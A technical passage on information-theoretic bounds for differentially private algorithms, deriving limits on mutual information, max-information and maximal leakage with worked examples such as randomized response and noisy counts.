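If the dataset s' is made up, Q depends only on s' and the algorithm, so someone who knows the algorithm can in principle calculate Q(w) for any output w. Calculating P_W(w) would also require the distribution of the training data, which a learner is often trying to discover. Q also stays the same if we revise our assumptions about the population.

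However, a fixed Q can overstate how much the output reveals. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues note that the average divergence from a reference equals the mutual information only if the reference is P_W. Any other reference gives a larger value. For randomized response with 1,000 independent fair bits and ε = 1, the average divergence is 111 nats when the reference is P_W and 231 nats when it is the output distribution for a dataset of 1,000 zeros.

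How far the average divergence exceeds the mutual information depends on how well s' matches the population. Suppose that 99 per cent of people have the bit 1. With 1,000 zeros as the reference dataset, the average divergence is about 457 nats. With 1,000 ones, it is 4.6 nats, which matches the mutual information to one decimal place. An analyst may use prior knowledge to choose s', as long as it does not come from S. A bad guess makes the divergence larger, but never larger than nε.

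Under the add-or-remove convention, using the empty dataset as the reference also improves the general bound. Comparing each P_s with P_W by the averaging argument gives only 2nε, because two training sets of size n can be 2n steps apart, where each step adds or removes one record. Every training set of size n is n steps from the empty dataset, so the mutual information is at most nε.

### A balanced reference dataset

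A well-chosen s' can lower the bound even when neighbouring datasets have equal size and the population is unknown. Suppose each record is a single bit and the learner ignores the order of its records, as the noisy count does. Let n be even, and let s' contain n/2 zeros and n/2 ones.

If S contains k ones, we can turn it into a dataset with n/2 ones by changing |k − n/2| bits. The result may have its zeros and ones in a different order from s', but a learner that ignores order has the same output distribution on both. Since k lies between 0 and n, the number of changes is at most n/2. Therefore

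−nε/2 ≤ ln [ P_s(w) / Q(w) ] ≤ nε/2

for almost every output, and the mutual information is at most nε/2. For 1,000 records and ε = 0.1, this is 50 nats instead of 100. If n is odd, s' has one more zero than ones, or the reverse, and the largest number of changes is (n + 1)/2.

The rearrangement of s' may depend on S, but the algorithm's output distribution on s' is the same under every rearrangement, so Q stays fixed. A rearranged copy of S would not work as the reference, because Q would then depend on S.

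The noisy count reaches the new limit of nε/2. Here Q is the Laplace distribution centred at n/2. If every real bit is 1, P_S is centred at n, and any released value of n or more has a log-likelihood ratio of nε/2. If the reference dataset were all zeros, the same outputs from the same algorithm would have a log-likelihood ratio of nε.

Balancing s' does not help when the learner's output depends on the order of the examples. In randomized response, for example, the bits have to match position by position, so whatever s' we choose, the training set with the opposite bit in every position differs from it in all n places.

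The gain also shrinks as the number of possible record values grows. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues define the distance between two unordered datasets as the smallest number of record changes that turns one into the other. This equals half the sum, over all record values, of the absolute difference between the value's counts in the two datasets. With m possible values, a balanced s' contains each of them n/m times. The training set farthest from s' consists of n copies of a single value, and turning it into s' takes n − n/m changes. This is n/2 for two values but 0.99n for 100 values, so the bound falls by only 1 per cent. Using the average of the output distributions on many made-up datasets as the reference can give a much lower bound when n is large compared with m.

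## From likelihood ratios to KL divergence and mutual information

Whatever made-up dataset we fix as the reference, the log-likelihood ratio ln [P_s(w)/Q(w)] lies between −nε and nε for almost every output w. KL(P_s ‖ Q) is the average of this ratio over outputs drawn from P_s, and an average cannot exceed a limit that every term obeys. Therefore

KL(P_s ‖ Q) ≤ nε

for every value s of the training set. The outputs that break the limit have probability zero under P_s, so they do not affect the average. The same argument with P_s and Q exchanged shows that KL(Q ‖ P_s) is also at most nε.

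### A sharper bound on the KL divergence

The average could equal nε only if every output were e^(nε) times as probable under P_s as under Q. This is impossible, because the probabilities under each distribution add up to 1. If some outputs are more probable under P_s, others must be less probable, and those contribute negative terms to the average.

Cuff and Yu calculate how much this lowers the average. Suppose the log-likelihood ratio lies between −a and a. Write r(w) for the ratio P_s(w)/Q(w), and draw w from Q. Then r lies between e^(−a) and e^a, its average is 1, and the KL divergence is the average of r ln r. The function r ln r is convex, so between the two extreme values of r its graph lies below the straight line that joins its endpoints. The average height of that line depends only on the average of r, which is 1. The KL divergence is therefore at most the height of the line at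 r = 1, which is

a(e^a − 1)/(e^a + 1) = a tanh(a/2).

Tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. The bound holds with equality when r takes only its two extreme values, as happens when a single survey respondent uses randomized response with ε = a.

Since tanh(x) is at most x and at most 1, setting a = nε gives

KL(P_s ‖ Q) ≤ nε tanh(nε/2) ≤ min(nε, n²ε²/2).

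The two simple bounds cross at nε = 2, where both equal 2 and the tanh bound is 1.52. The relative gap between the simpler form and the tanh bound is largest at this point.

For a whole training set, nε is usually far above 2, so the tanh bound is almost the same as nε. With 1,000 records, the quadratic bound is smaller than nε only if ε is below 0.002. The tanh bound is more useful for comparing datasets that differ in only a few records. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues state the same inequality with the number of differing records, k, in place of n. At ε = 0.1, it limits the KL divergence to 0.005 nats for one changed record and 0.46 nats for ten.

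The proof multiplies the ratios along the chain before taking the average because KL divergences do not add up along a chain. For example, suppose an algorithm releases the count of yes answers with Laplace noise. The divergence between its outputs on a dataset of n people who all answer no and one of n people who all answer yes is nε − 1 + e^(−nε), or 99 nats for n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1. Changing one answer at a time gives a thousand steps of 0.005 nats, which sum to only 5 nats.

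The noisy count comes close to the tanh bound, but no ε-DP algorithm reaches it exactly for datasets that differ in two or more records. If they differ in two, equality would require every output's probability to change by a factor of exactly e^(2ε) or e^(−2ε). Changing each record would then have to multiply or divide that probability by the full e^ε. At ε = 1, the output probabilities on the intermediate dataset, with only one record changed, would add up to only 0.65 instead of 1.

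### The golden formula

The remaining step is from a divergence that holds for each training set to the mutual information between S and W. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues use an identity known as the golden formula. Draw S from the population, run the algorithm to get W, and split the log-likelihood ratio into two parts:

ln [P_S(W)/Q(W)] = ln [P_S(W)/P_W(W)] + ln [P_W(W)/Q(W)].

Now average over S and W. The left-hand side becomes the average of KL(P_S ‖ Q) over training sets. The first term on the right becomes I(W;S), by definition. The second term involves only W, whose distribution is P_W, so its average is KL(P_W ‖ Q). Rearranging gives

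I(W;S) = average of KL(P_S ‖ Q) − KL(P_W ‖ Q).

The subtraction makes sense because ε-DP keeps both terms finite. A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping the last term can only increase the right-hand side:

I(W;S) ≤ average of KL(P_S ‖ Q) ≤ nε tanh(nε/2) ≤ nε.

Cuff and Yu state a slightly weaker version, with a limit of min(nε, n²ε²).

The identity also explains the earlier figures for randomized response with 1,000 independent fair bits and ε = 1. With a reference dataset of 1,000 zeros, the average divergence is 231 nats. Under P_W each reported bit is a fair coin flip, while under Q it is 1 with probability 0.269, so KL(P_W ‖ Q) is 120 nats. The mutual information is the difference, 231 − 120 = 111 nats.

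The derivation requires the same Q for every training set. If Q changed with S, the second term would no longer be a KL divergence, and its average could be negative. It is negative when the real training set is also used as the reference.

The derivation does not require the records to be independent. The bound on KL(P_s ‖ Q) holds for every s, and the distribution of S only determines the weights in the average. The result therefore covers records from members of one family or successive readings from one patient, although a smaller bound is available when the records are independent.

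### Averaging over a random reference dataset

The nε bound allows for the possibility that the training set differs from the reference in every position. If we know something about the population, we can use the actual number of differences. For a fixed s', let d(S, s') be the Hamming distance between S and s'. Group privacy limits KL(P_S ‖ Q) to ε × d(S, s'), so

I(W;S) ≤ ε × average of d(S, s').

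This holds for every choice of s', and therefore also on average over many choices. Let S' be an independent copy of the training set, meaning a second dataset drawn from the same population without reference to the first. Averaging over its values gives

I(W;S) ≤ ε × average of d(S, S').

The average distance is the sum, over all positions, of the probability that two independent draws of that record differ. This holds even if the records within a dataset depend on one another, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

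If each record is a fair bit, two draws differ half the time and the bound is nε/2. If 99 per cent of people have the bit 1, two draws differ with probability 0.0198. For 1,000 such records and ε = 1, the bound falls from 1,000 nats to 19.8. If everyone has the same known bit, the bound is zero, which is correct. But if records contain measurements with many decimal places, two draws almost never match, and the bound is again nε.

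When a learner ignores the order of its records, the distance between unordered datasets can replace the Hamming distance. For bits, this distance is the difference between the two counts of 1s. Two samples of 1,000 independent fair bits differ by about 18 on average, so at ε = 0.1 the mutual information is at most 1.8 nats, while the Hamming-distance bound nε is 100 nats.

A random copy is never better than the best fixed reference, because the average over all values of S' cannot be lower than its smallest term. In the population where 99 per cent have the bit 1, a reference of 1,000 ones differs from S in 10 places on average, so the bound is 10 nats at ε = 1. A random copy makes the bound about twice as large, but with it we don't have to search for a good reference.

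The bound can still be far too high when records are related. For the 25 respondents who share one fair bit, S and S' agree everywhere or differ everywhere, each with probability one half. The average distance is 12.5, so at ε = 1 the bound is 12.5 nats, but the training set contains only ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of information.

### Max-information and the worst output

Mutual information is an average, so it can be small even if an occasional output reveals a great deal. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* introduces a stricter measure, max-information, which is determined by the most revealing output. It is the largest value of

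ln [ P(S = s | W = w) / P(S = s) ]

over all datasets s and outputs w that can occur. By Bayes' rule, this is the same as the largest value of ln [P_s(w)/P_W(w)]. The paper measures it in bits.

Under ε-DP, max-information is at most nε, by the earlier comparison of P_s with P_W. Comparing both with Q, the output distribution on a single made-up dataset, would give a weaker bound of 2nε, because the step from P_s to Q could add nε and the step from Q to P_W could add another nε. The golden formula has no counterpart for maxima that would remove the second term.

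Suppose an attacker wants to guess a secret that depends on the training set, such as one person's diagnosis or the list of everyone who answered yes. If max-information is at most k, no output raises the probability of any dataset by more than a factor of e^k. The probability that the secret has a particular value is a weighted sum of the probabilities of datasets, so no output raises it by more than a factor of e^k either, whatever the secret is.

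Mutual information gives a much weaker guarantee about rare events than max-information does. If an event would have a probability of one in a million when the output is unrelated to the training set, max-information of 1 bit limits its actual probability to two in a million. With mutual information of 1 bit, the probability can be as high as 2.5 per cent, according to a formula in the same paper. The paper also defines an approximate version of max-information, which allows the limit to fail with a small probability and is useful for proving generalization.

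### Maximal leakage and the average output

Maximal leakage lies between these two measures. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) defines it through an attacker who makes one guess at a secret. The secret must take finitely many values and may depend on the training set in any way, including at random. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the attacker's best guess is right after seeing the output, averaged over outputs, and the same probability without seeing the output, for the secret that makes this ratio largest.

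Suppose there are 100 equally common jobs, and a survey asks one person whether they are a nurse. The person answers by randomized response with ε = 1, and an attacker tries to guess their job. Without the answer, any guess is right 1 per cent of the time. After a yes, the best guess is "nurse", which is right 2.67 per cent of the time. After a no, the best guess is any other job, which is right 1.01 per cent of the time. Averaged over both answers, the attacker is right 1.46 per cent of the time. Max-information uses the more revealing answer and equals ln 2.67 = 0.98. Maximal leakage uses the average and equals ln 1.46 = 0.38.

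Issa and colleagues prove that no other secret gives a higher ratio in such a case, because maximal leakage has a simple formula. For finitely many datasets and outputs,

maximal leakage = ln [ sum over w of the largest P_s(w) ],

where s ranges over the datasets that the population can produce. In the example, the largest probability of each answer is 0.731, and the two add up to 1.46.

To see why the sum is an upper limit, suppose the attacker guesses the value u after seeing w. The probability that the output is w and the secret is u is a weighted sum of P_s(w) over the datasets, where each weight is the probability that the dataset occurs together with u. The weights add up to the probability of u, so this probability is at most the largest P_s(w) times the probability of u. Adding up this bound over all outputs gives the formula. Issa and colleagues show that some secret reaches the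 limit by splitting the more common datasets into pieces of equal probability, much as the 99 other jobs split the answer "not a nurse".

The nε bound follows directly from the formula. By group privacy, P_s(w) is at most e^(nε) × Q(w) for every s, so the largest P_s(w) is too. The probabilities Q(w) add up to 1, so the sum in the formula is at most e^(nε) and maximal leakage is at most nε. This argument works with any fixed reference, so using a balanced reference dataset lowers the bound to nε/2 for learners that ignore the order of their bits, although max-information can still approach nε.

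The two measures can differ greatly. For a noisy count of 1,000 bits at ε = 0.1, replacing the sum by an integral gives a maximal leakage of at most ln 49.8 = 3.9 nats. But if the population almost always produces 1,000 zeros and very rarely produces 1,000 ones, max-information is close to 100 nats. An output near 1,000 would then enormously raise the probability of the rare dataset, but such outputs hardly ever occur.

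Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues give the largest value of ln [P_s(w)/P_W(w)] as a formula for maximal leakage, but this quantity is max-information. In the nurse example, it equals 0.98, while the maximal leakage is 0.38. The error does not affect their nε bound, which they derive separately, using group privacy.

Maximal leakage also covers attackers stronger than the one in its definition. Issa and colleagues show that its value stays the same if the attacker may choose which secret to guess after seeing the output, or may make several guesses.

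### Guessing the whole dataset

One particular secret is the training set itself. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011), in *Differential Privacy: on the trade-off between Utility and Information Leakage*, study how much an output helps an attacker who gets a single guess at all n records. Their measure, min-entropy leakage, is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of a correct guess with and without the output. If each record can take v values, they prove that for every population

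min-entropy leakage ≤ n ln [ v e^ε / (v − 1 + e^ε) ].

The formula uses base-2 logarithms. A companion paper, *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow* (2011), derives the same bound by counting datasets, but its final theorem has a stray minus sign.

The counting argument assumes that all v^n datasets are equally likely, the case where this leakage is largest. By the symmetry of the Hamming distance, we need only consider algorithms with one output for each dataset. The attacker guesses s when they see the output that belongs to s, and every dataset produces its own output with the same probability m.

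Now fix one dataset s. The number of datasets that differ from it in exactly d records is C(n, d) × (v − 1)^d, where C(n, d) is the number of ways to choose d records out of n. By group privacy, the output that belongs to any of these datasets has probability at least m e^(−dε) when the algorithm runs on s. All output probabilities on s add up to 1, so

m × [sum over d of C(n, d) (v − 1)^d e^(−dε)] ≤ 1.

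By the binomial theorem, the sum equals [1 + (v − 1)e^(−ε)]^n. The attacker's probability m of guessing correctly is therefore at most [e^ε/(v − 1 + e^ε)]^n. Dividing this by v^(−n), the probability that a blind guess is correct, and taking the logarithm gives the bound.

Randomized response with v values attains this bound. Each person reports their true value with probability e^ε/(v − 1 + e^ε) and otherwise picks one of the other values at random. The best guess of the true values is then the list of reports, which is right if everyone told the truth.

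The bound is always below nε, because it equals nε minus n ln [1 + (e^ε − 1)/v]. The correction is large when each record has few possible values. For 1,000 records and ε = 0.1, the bound is 48.8 nats if records are bits and 98.9 nats if they have 100 possible values. It also lowers the earlier upper bound on an attacker's chance of reconstructing 1,000 fair bits from the output of a 0.1-DP algorithm, from 10^(−257) to about 10^(−280).

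This result about one secret also limits the leakage of every other secret. If all v^n datasets can occur, maximal leakage equals the min-entropy leakage under a uniform distribution over them, and if some cannot occur, maximal leakage is no larger than that. The formula from Alvim and colleagues is therefore also an upper bound on maximal leakage and on mutual information, which never exceeds maximal leakage.

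### How the measures compare

*Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage* (2019) points out that a limit of k nats on max-information implies the same limit on maximal leakage. If P_s(w) is at most e^k × P_W(w) for every s, then the sum in the formula for maximal leakage is at most e^k. A limit on maximal leakage implies the same limit on mutual information and on min-entropy leakage.

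Either mutual information or min-entropy leakage can be larger. For one fair bit and randomized response at ε = 1, mutual information is 0.11 nats and min-entropy leakage is 0.38 nats. If only 1 per cent of people have the bit 1, the attacker's best guess is 0 whichever bit is reported, so min-entropy leakage is zero but mutual information is still positive.

None of the implications can be reversed, even up to a constant factor. Issa and colleagues prove this for maximal leakage and mutual information by increasing the noise in a single reported bit. For a fair bit at ε = 0.1, maximal leakage is 39 times the mutual information, and the ratio grows without limit as ε falls.

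The two measures can rank algorithms in opposite orders. Issa and colleagues use an example from the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith in which the secret is 80 random bits. One program publishes the whole secret in an eighth of cases and nothing useful otherwise. Another always publishes the first 11 bits. The first program has lower mutual information, 10.2 bits against 11, but an attacker with one guess finds the whole secret at least an eighth of the time, compared with a chance of 1 in 2^69 for the second program.

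For ε-DP algorithms, nε is an upper bound on all of these measures. Cuff and Yu prove the same bound for the family of Sibson's mutual information of order α, which includes ordinary mutual information (α = 1) and maximal leakage (α → ∞). The table gives the bounds in nats for three values of nε, which correspond to ε = 0.0001, 0.002 and 0.1 for 1,000 records.

| Upper bound | nε = 0.1 | nε = 2 | nε = 100 |
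|---|---|---|---|
| Max-information | 0.1 | 2 | 100 |
| Maximal leakage, any records | 0.1 | 2 | 100 |
| Maximal leakage and min-entropy leakage, 1,000 bits | 0.050 | 1.00 | 48.8 |
| Mutual information, any records | 0.0050 | 1.52 | 100 |
| Mutual information, 1,000 bits | 0.0050 | 1.00 | 48.8 |
| Factor by which an output can raise the chance of guessing a secret, any records | 1.11 | 7.39 | 2.7 × 10^43 |

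When nε is small, the bound on mutual information is much smaller than the bound on max-information. At nε = 0.1, it is a twentieth as large. When nε is large, the two general bounds are practically equal, and getting different bounds requires knowledge of the records or the algorithm.

In the last row, where nε = 100, the bound on guessing can also be too weak to be useful. For a random 128-bit encryption key, a blind guess has about a 3 in 10^39 chance of being right. If all 1,000 records contain the same key, the bound multiplies this chance by 2.7 × 10^43, which gives a number above 1, so it does not protect the key. If only one record contains the key and the other records are independent of it, the factor is e^0.1, or 1.11, and the key remains practically impossible to guess.

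## Two assumptions that lower the bound: independent records and finitely many record values

The nε bound on mutual information holds for every population and every ε-DP algorithm, but two common assumptions can lower it. If the records are independent, the bound falls to nε²/8, which is smaller whenever ε is below 8. If the learner ignores the order of the records and each record has a fixed number of possible values, the bound grows only with the logarithm of nε.

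### Splitting the information record by record

Write S_1, …, S_n for the n records. The chain rule for mutual information splits what W reveals about the training set into one term per record:

I(W;S) = I(W;S_1) + I(W;S_2 | S_1) + … + I(W;S_n | S_1, …, S_(n−1)).

Each term is the average information that W gives about one record to someone who already knows the records after the bar. The rule holds for every population.

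Differential privacy directly limits a slightly different quantity, which is the information about record i for someone who knows all n − 1 other records. Independence connects the two. Suppose someone knows records 1 to i − 1 and receives the later records together with W. Extra data cannot reduce the information about record i, so

I(W;S_i | earlier records) ≤ I(W and later records; S_i | earlier records).

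By the chain rule again, the right-hand side is the information that the later records give about S_i, plus I(W;S_i | all other records). If the records are independent, the first of these is zero. Therefore

I(W;S) ≤ sum over i of I(W;S_i | all other records).

*Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Feldman and Steinke, 2017) proves this inequality and points out where it needs independence. The inequality fails in the earlier example of 25 respondents who share one bit, where the right-hand side is zero but W reveals almost all of the bit's 0.69 nats. With enough copied records, the mutual information can also exceed nε²/8.

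### At most ε²/8 nats per record

It remains to bound one term. Fix the other n − 1 records and let z stand for the value of record i. Write P_z for the output distribution when the record has value z, and P for the average of P_z over the population. For a particular output w, let

Y(z) = ln [ P_z(w) / P(w) ].

Changing z produces a neighbouring dataset, so any two values of Y(z) differ by at most ε. The average of Y(z) over z, given the output w, is the information that w provides about the record. The aim is to show that this average is at most ε²/8.

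By Bayes' rule, the probability of z given w is its original probability times e^(Y(z)). When we average e^(−Y) given w, the two exponentials cancel, so the average is the sum of the original probabilities, which is 1.

Hoeffding's lemma says that if a random quantity X stays within an interval of length c, then

ln (average of e^X) ≤ average of X + c²/8.

To see why, consider ln (average of e^(tX)) as a function of t. At t = 0, its value is zero and its slope is the average of X. Its second derivative is the variance of X under a reweighted distribution, which is at most c²/4 because X lies in an interval of length c. Integrating twice from t = 0 to t = 1 shows that the function's value at t = 1 exceeds the average of X by at most c²/8.

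Now take X = −Y and c = ε. The left-hand side is ln 1 = 0, so

0 ≤ −(average of Y) + ε²/8,

and the average of Y is at most ε²/8. This holds for almost every output w and all values of the other records, so it also holds on average. Adding up the n terms gives

I(W;S) ≤ nε²/8.

For 1,000 independent records and ε = 0.1, the bound is 1.25 nats instead of 100. The records need not come from the same distribution, and they may have infinitely many possible values.

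### Where the factor of four comes from

In *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, Bun and Steinke (2016) prove two results that together give a weaker bound, nε²/2. Every ε-DP algorithm satisfies a relaxed form of privacy with parameter ρ = ε²/2. If the records are independent, the output of any algorithm that satisfies this relaxed definition carries at most ρn nats of information about the training set.

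Their proof compares the output distribution for one value of a record with the distributions for all its other values. Mutual information compares that distribution only with the average over all values, which is closer to it. For a single fair bit and randomized response with ε = 0.1, the KL divergence between the two output distributions is 0.0050 nats, but the divergence from either one to their average is only 0.00125 nats. The average lies about halfway between them, and for small ε the divergence grows with the square of the separation, so it is about a quarter as large.

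Feldman and Steinke assume even less than differential privacy. For each record, they use a separate reference distribution that may depend on the other n − 1 records but not on that one. They then average the n divergences of the output distribution from these references. If the records are independent, the mutual information between the training set and the output is at most n times this average.

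This uses a reference that failed on its own earlier, the training set with only its first bit set to 0. For randomized response with 1,000 fair bits and ε = 1, setting each bit to 0 in turn and adding up the divergences gives 231 nats. This total is a valid upper bound because the bits are independent. Feldman and Steinke warn that their condition is unsuitable as a definition of privacy, because an average over records can hide very poor protection for one person.

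### The exact value for randomized response

Randomized response shows how close nε²/8 is to the truth. If the n true bits are independent and fair, each reported bit is also a fair coin flip, with entropy ln 2. Given the true bit, the report is correct with probability p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε), and the remaining uncertainty is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln (1 − p). The mutual information is n times the difference:

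I(W;S) = n [ ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln (1 − p) ].

For 1,000 bits, the formula and the three bounds give the following values in nats.

| ε | Mutual information | nε²/8 | nε²/2 | nε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.248 | 1.25 | 5 | 100 |
| 1 | 111 | 125 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 328 | 500 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 603 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |

As ε goes to zero, the exact value approaches nε²/8, so no constant smaller than 1/8 works for all ε-DP algorithms. At ε = 1 and n = 1,000, the exact value is 14 nats below the bound of 125, mostly because the records are bits. If each record instead takes one of three equally common values, randomized response carries 123.3 nats about the records.

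The bound is not very useful for large ε. A thousand fair bits contain only 693 nats, and nε²/8 exceeds this once ε is above 2.35.

The bound also does not depend on how varied the population is. In the earlier example, where 99 per cent of people have the bit 1, the bound is still 125 nats at ε = 1, although the output of randomized response carries only 4.6 nats.

### Families, repeated measurements and unknown populations

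Real records are often independent between groups but related within them, as when a survey includes several members of each household. Bun and Steinke treat each group as one large record. If every group has g records, then by group privacy the argument above applies with gε in place of ε. There are n/g groups, and the bound becomes

I(W;S) ≤ (n/g) × (gε)²/8 = g × nε²/8.

With 1,000 people in households of four and ε = 0.1, the bound is 5 nats. The corresponding bound with Bun and Steinke's constant is 20 nats.

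If the whole dataset is one group, then g = n and the bound is n²ε²/8, which requires no independence. This bound is smaller than nε when nε is below 8. At nε = 2, it is 0.5 nats, while the general tanh bound is 1.52 nats.

Independence also depends on what the observer knows about the population. The records of people drawn at random from a town are independent if the observer knows the share of smokers in the town. Otherwise, each record gives information about that share and so about the other records. An observer who considers m possible populations, with independent records in each, can learn at most ln m nats about which population is the true one. For that observer, the output therefore carries at most ln m + nε²/8 nats about the training set.

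### Learners that ignore order

Even when the records are independent, the bound can be loose. For 10,000 fair bits at ε = 1, nε²/8 is 1,250 nats, but the noisy count carries only about 3.6 nats about the bits. The bound doesn't account for the fact that the count depends only on how many bits are 1, not on which ones.

Randomized response shows how much order can matter. Suppose 1,000 people send in their noisy bits at ε = 1, and someone shuffles the bits before releasing them. The number of reported 1s stays the same, so the estimate of the number of true 1s is as accurate as before. But the mutual information drops from 111 nats to about 0.12, because nearly all of it concerned which person had which bit.

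Many learning algorithms ignore the order of the training records, for instance because they shuffle them first or use only sums over them. In 2021, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues studied such algorithms when each record can take only a finite number of values, |Z|. In their example, a model predicts whether an intensive-care patient will survive a treatment. Doctors describe each patient by a few categories, such as blood pressure in one of five ranges, which gives 100 possible records.

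For such a learner, the number of times each value occurs determines the output distribution. Each count is between 0 and n, and the first |Z| − 1 counts determine the last, so there are at most (n + 1)^(|Z|−1) distinguishable datasets. Whatever the algorithm does,

I(W;S) ≤ (|Z| − 1) ln(n + 1).

For a million bits, this is 13.8 nats. It holds even for an algorithm that publishes the exact counts, with no privacy at all.

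### Many reference datasets instead of one

To lower this figure further with differential privacy, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues replace the single reference dataset by a mixture of many. Choose M made-up datasets and let Q_1, …, Q_M be the output distributions on them. Give each a positive weight ω_b, with weights that add up to 1, and let the reference distribution be

Q = ω_1 Q_1 + … + ω_M Q_M.

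Then for every distribution P and every component b,

KL(P ‖ Q) ≤ KL(P ‖ Q_b) + ln(1/ω_b).

The proof takes one line. All terms in the mixture are non-negative, so Q(w) is at least ω_b Q_b(w), and therefore

ln [P(w)/Q(w)] ≤ ln [P(w)/Q_b(w)] + ln(1/ω_b).

Averaging over outputs drawn from P gives the result.

The inequality holds for every b, so we may pick the component nearest to the real training set S. The golden formula still applies even though this choice depends on S, because we fix all the components and weights in advance, which keeps Q independent of S. With equal weights, choosing among M datasets adds ln M to the bound.

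For a training set of a million bits and ε = 0.1, a single balanced reference dataset may differ from the training set in up to 500,000 records, so the bound is 50,000 nats. With 47,620 reference datasets whose numbers of 1s are spaced 21 apart, one always has a number of 1s within 10 of the training set's. The divergence from that dataset's component of the mixture is at most 10 × 0.1 = 1 nat, and the mixture adds ln 47,620 ≈ 10.8 nats, so the bound falls to 11.8 nats.

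The bound depends on the spacing of the references. If they are 201 apart, ln M falls to 8.5, but the training set may differ from the nearest reference in up to 100 records, and the total rises to 18.5 nats. If there is a reference for every possible count, the distance is zero and the total is 13.8 nats, the same as without privacy. The best spacing is on the order of 1/ε, since roughly that many records must change before the output distribution changes much.

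Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues also prove a sharper version of the lemma, in which every component contributes:

KL(P ‖ Q) ≤ −ln [ sum over b of ω_b e^(−KL(P ‖ Q_b)) ].

This version improves on the simple one when several components are about equally close to P. For example, with two components of weight one half, each at a divergence of 1 nat from P, it gives a bound of 1 nat, while the simple version gives 1.69 nats.

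### A cover for any number of record values

When records can take more than two values, the reference datasets have to cover a space of |Z| − 1 dimensions, in which a dataset's coordinates are its first |Z| − 1 counts. Dividing each axis from 0 to n into t equal intervals cuts this space into t^(|Z|−1) boxes. The reference datasets are then one dataset from each box that contains a possible dataset.

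Two datasets in the same box differ by at most n/t in each of the first |Z| − 1 counts. The last count makes up the total, so it differs by at most (|Z| − 1)n/t. The distance between unordered datasets is half the sum of all these differences, so it is at most (|Z| − 1)n/t. Group privacy multiplies this by ε, the mixture adds the logarithm of the number of boxes, and the result is

KL(P_s ‖ Q) ≤ (|Z| − 1) × (εn/t + ln t).

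The right-hand side is smallest at t = εn, where the bracket equals 1 + ln(εn) = ln(eεn). Since t must be a whole number, round εn up. For ε up to 1, this never costs more than adding 1 inside the logarithm, which gives the bound of Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues:

I(W;S) ≤ (|Z| − 1) ln(1 + eεn).

The result is stated for independent draws from one population, but it also covers related records because the divergence bound holds for every dataset s.

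For a million one-bit records and ε = 0.1, the bound is 12.5 nats, while nε is 100,000. Most of this reduction comes from ignoring the order of the records, which alone limits the information to 13.8 nats. Going from no privacy to ε = 0.1 removes only 1.3 more. Each further tenfold reduction in ε removes about 2.3 nats per dimension, as long as nε stays well above 1.

The information in a noisy count can grow logarithmically with the number of records n, as the bound does. Suppose the number of 1s among a million records is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a million, which makes the records strongly dependent. At ε = 0.1, the noisy count then carries about 9.8 nats, which is 2.7 nats below the bound, and this gap stays almost the same as n grows. If the bits are independent and fair, the count varies much less, and the noisy count carries about 3.6 nats.

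The bound can fail without the condition on order. With 1,000 fair bits and ε = 1, the output of unshuffled randomized response carries 111 nats of information about the bits, but the formula would give a bound of only 7.9 nats.

### Tightening the cover

The grid contains many boxes that no dataset can occupy, because the counts cannot add up to more than n. With three record values and four intervals per axis, only 10 of the 16 squares are needed. The needed fraction shrinks quickly as the number of record values grows, and is roughly 1/(|Z| − 1)! when t is large. For 100 record values, 5,000 records and ε = 0.1, the simple formula gives 714 nats, which is more than the 485 nats needed to publish all the counts exactly. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues reduce the bound to 364 nats by counting only the needed boxes.

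*On the Generalization Error of Differentially Private Algorithms via Typicality* (Liu, Shiu and colleagues, 2026) improves the mixture lemma. The simple lemma keeps only one component of the mixture, Q_b, the algorithm's output distribution on the reference dataset s_b nearest the training set. The other components are output distributions of the same ε-DP algorithm, so one whose reference dataset is at distance d from s_b assigns every event at least e^(−dε) times the probability that Q_b does. The improved lemma therefore also counts that component's weight, multiplied by e^(−dε).

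Their theorems for general datasets use one such extra component, which can lower the bound from the same cover by at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. In the first theorem, they allow for the extra dataset being as far away as possible, at distance n. This makes the bound strictly smaller, but for nε = 100,000 the saving is less than 10^(−43,000) nats. In the second, they use a nearby dataset and count only the necessary boxes. For a million bits and ε = 0.1, this lowers the bound from 12.5 to 12.2 nats.

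For bits, we can easily keep all the components of a mixture that gives equal weight to one reference dataset for each of the n + 1 possible counts of ones. If S contains k ones, the dataset with j ones contributes at least e^(−ε|j − k|)/(n + 1) times P_S(A) to the mixture's probability of any event A. The sum of these factors is smallest when k is 0 or n, where it equals 10.5/(n + 1) at ε = 0.1. For n = 1,000,000, the divergence is therefore at most ln(1,000,001/10.5) = 11.5 nats, and we don't need to choose a grid.

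A larger saving is possible if the records are independent draws from one population. The counts then rarely stray from their expected values by more than about √(n ln n), so only that smaller region needs a fine cover. Datasets outside it have a divergence of at most nε, but they are so rare that they add almost nothing to the average. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues introduced this method, and their version gives 13.8 nats for a million bits at ε = 0.1. This is worse than their simple cover because they treat the two counts as separate dimensions, although one determines the other. Liu and colleagues correct for this and obtain 8.0 nats. With 100 record values and 5,000 records, though, their version gives about 403 nats, while the cover of all datasets gives 364.

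Liu and colleagues also apply the cover to maximal leakage, which limits how much an output can help an attacker to guess any secret. For ε between 1/n and 1, they prove that

maximal leakage ≤ (|Z| − 1) ln [ e(nε + 1) ].

The proof uses the formula for maximal leakage. For each output, the largest probability over all datasets is at most e^((|Z|−1)εn/t) times the largest probability over the reference datasets. The sum of these reference maxima over all outputs is at most the number of reference datasets. For a dataset of a million bits and ε = 0.1, an output can therefore multiply the average chance of guessing a secret by at most 272,000. The general bound of nε allows a factor of e^100,000.

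### Which bound is smallest

The table compares the bounds in nats at ε = 0.1. The last column uses Liu and colleagues' second theorem, which covers all datasets. The third row is one of their test cases, meant to resemble large logs of search queries or web addresses.

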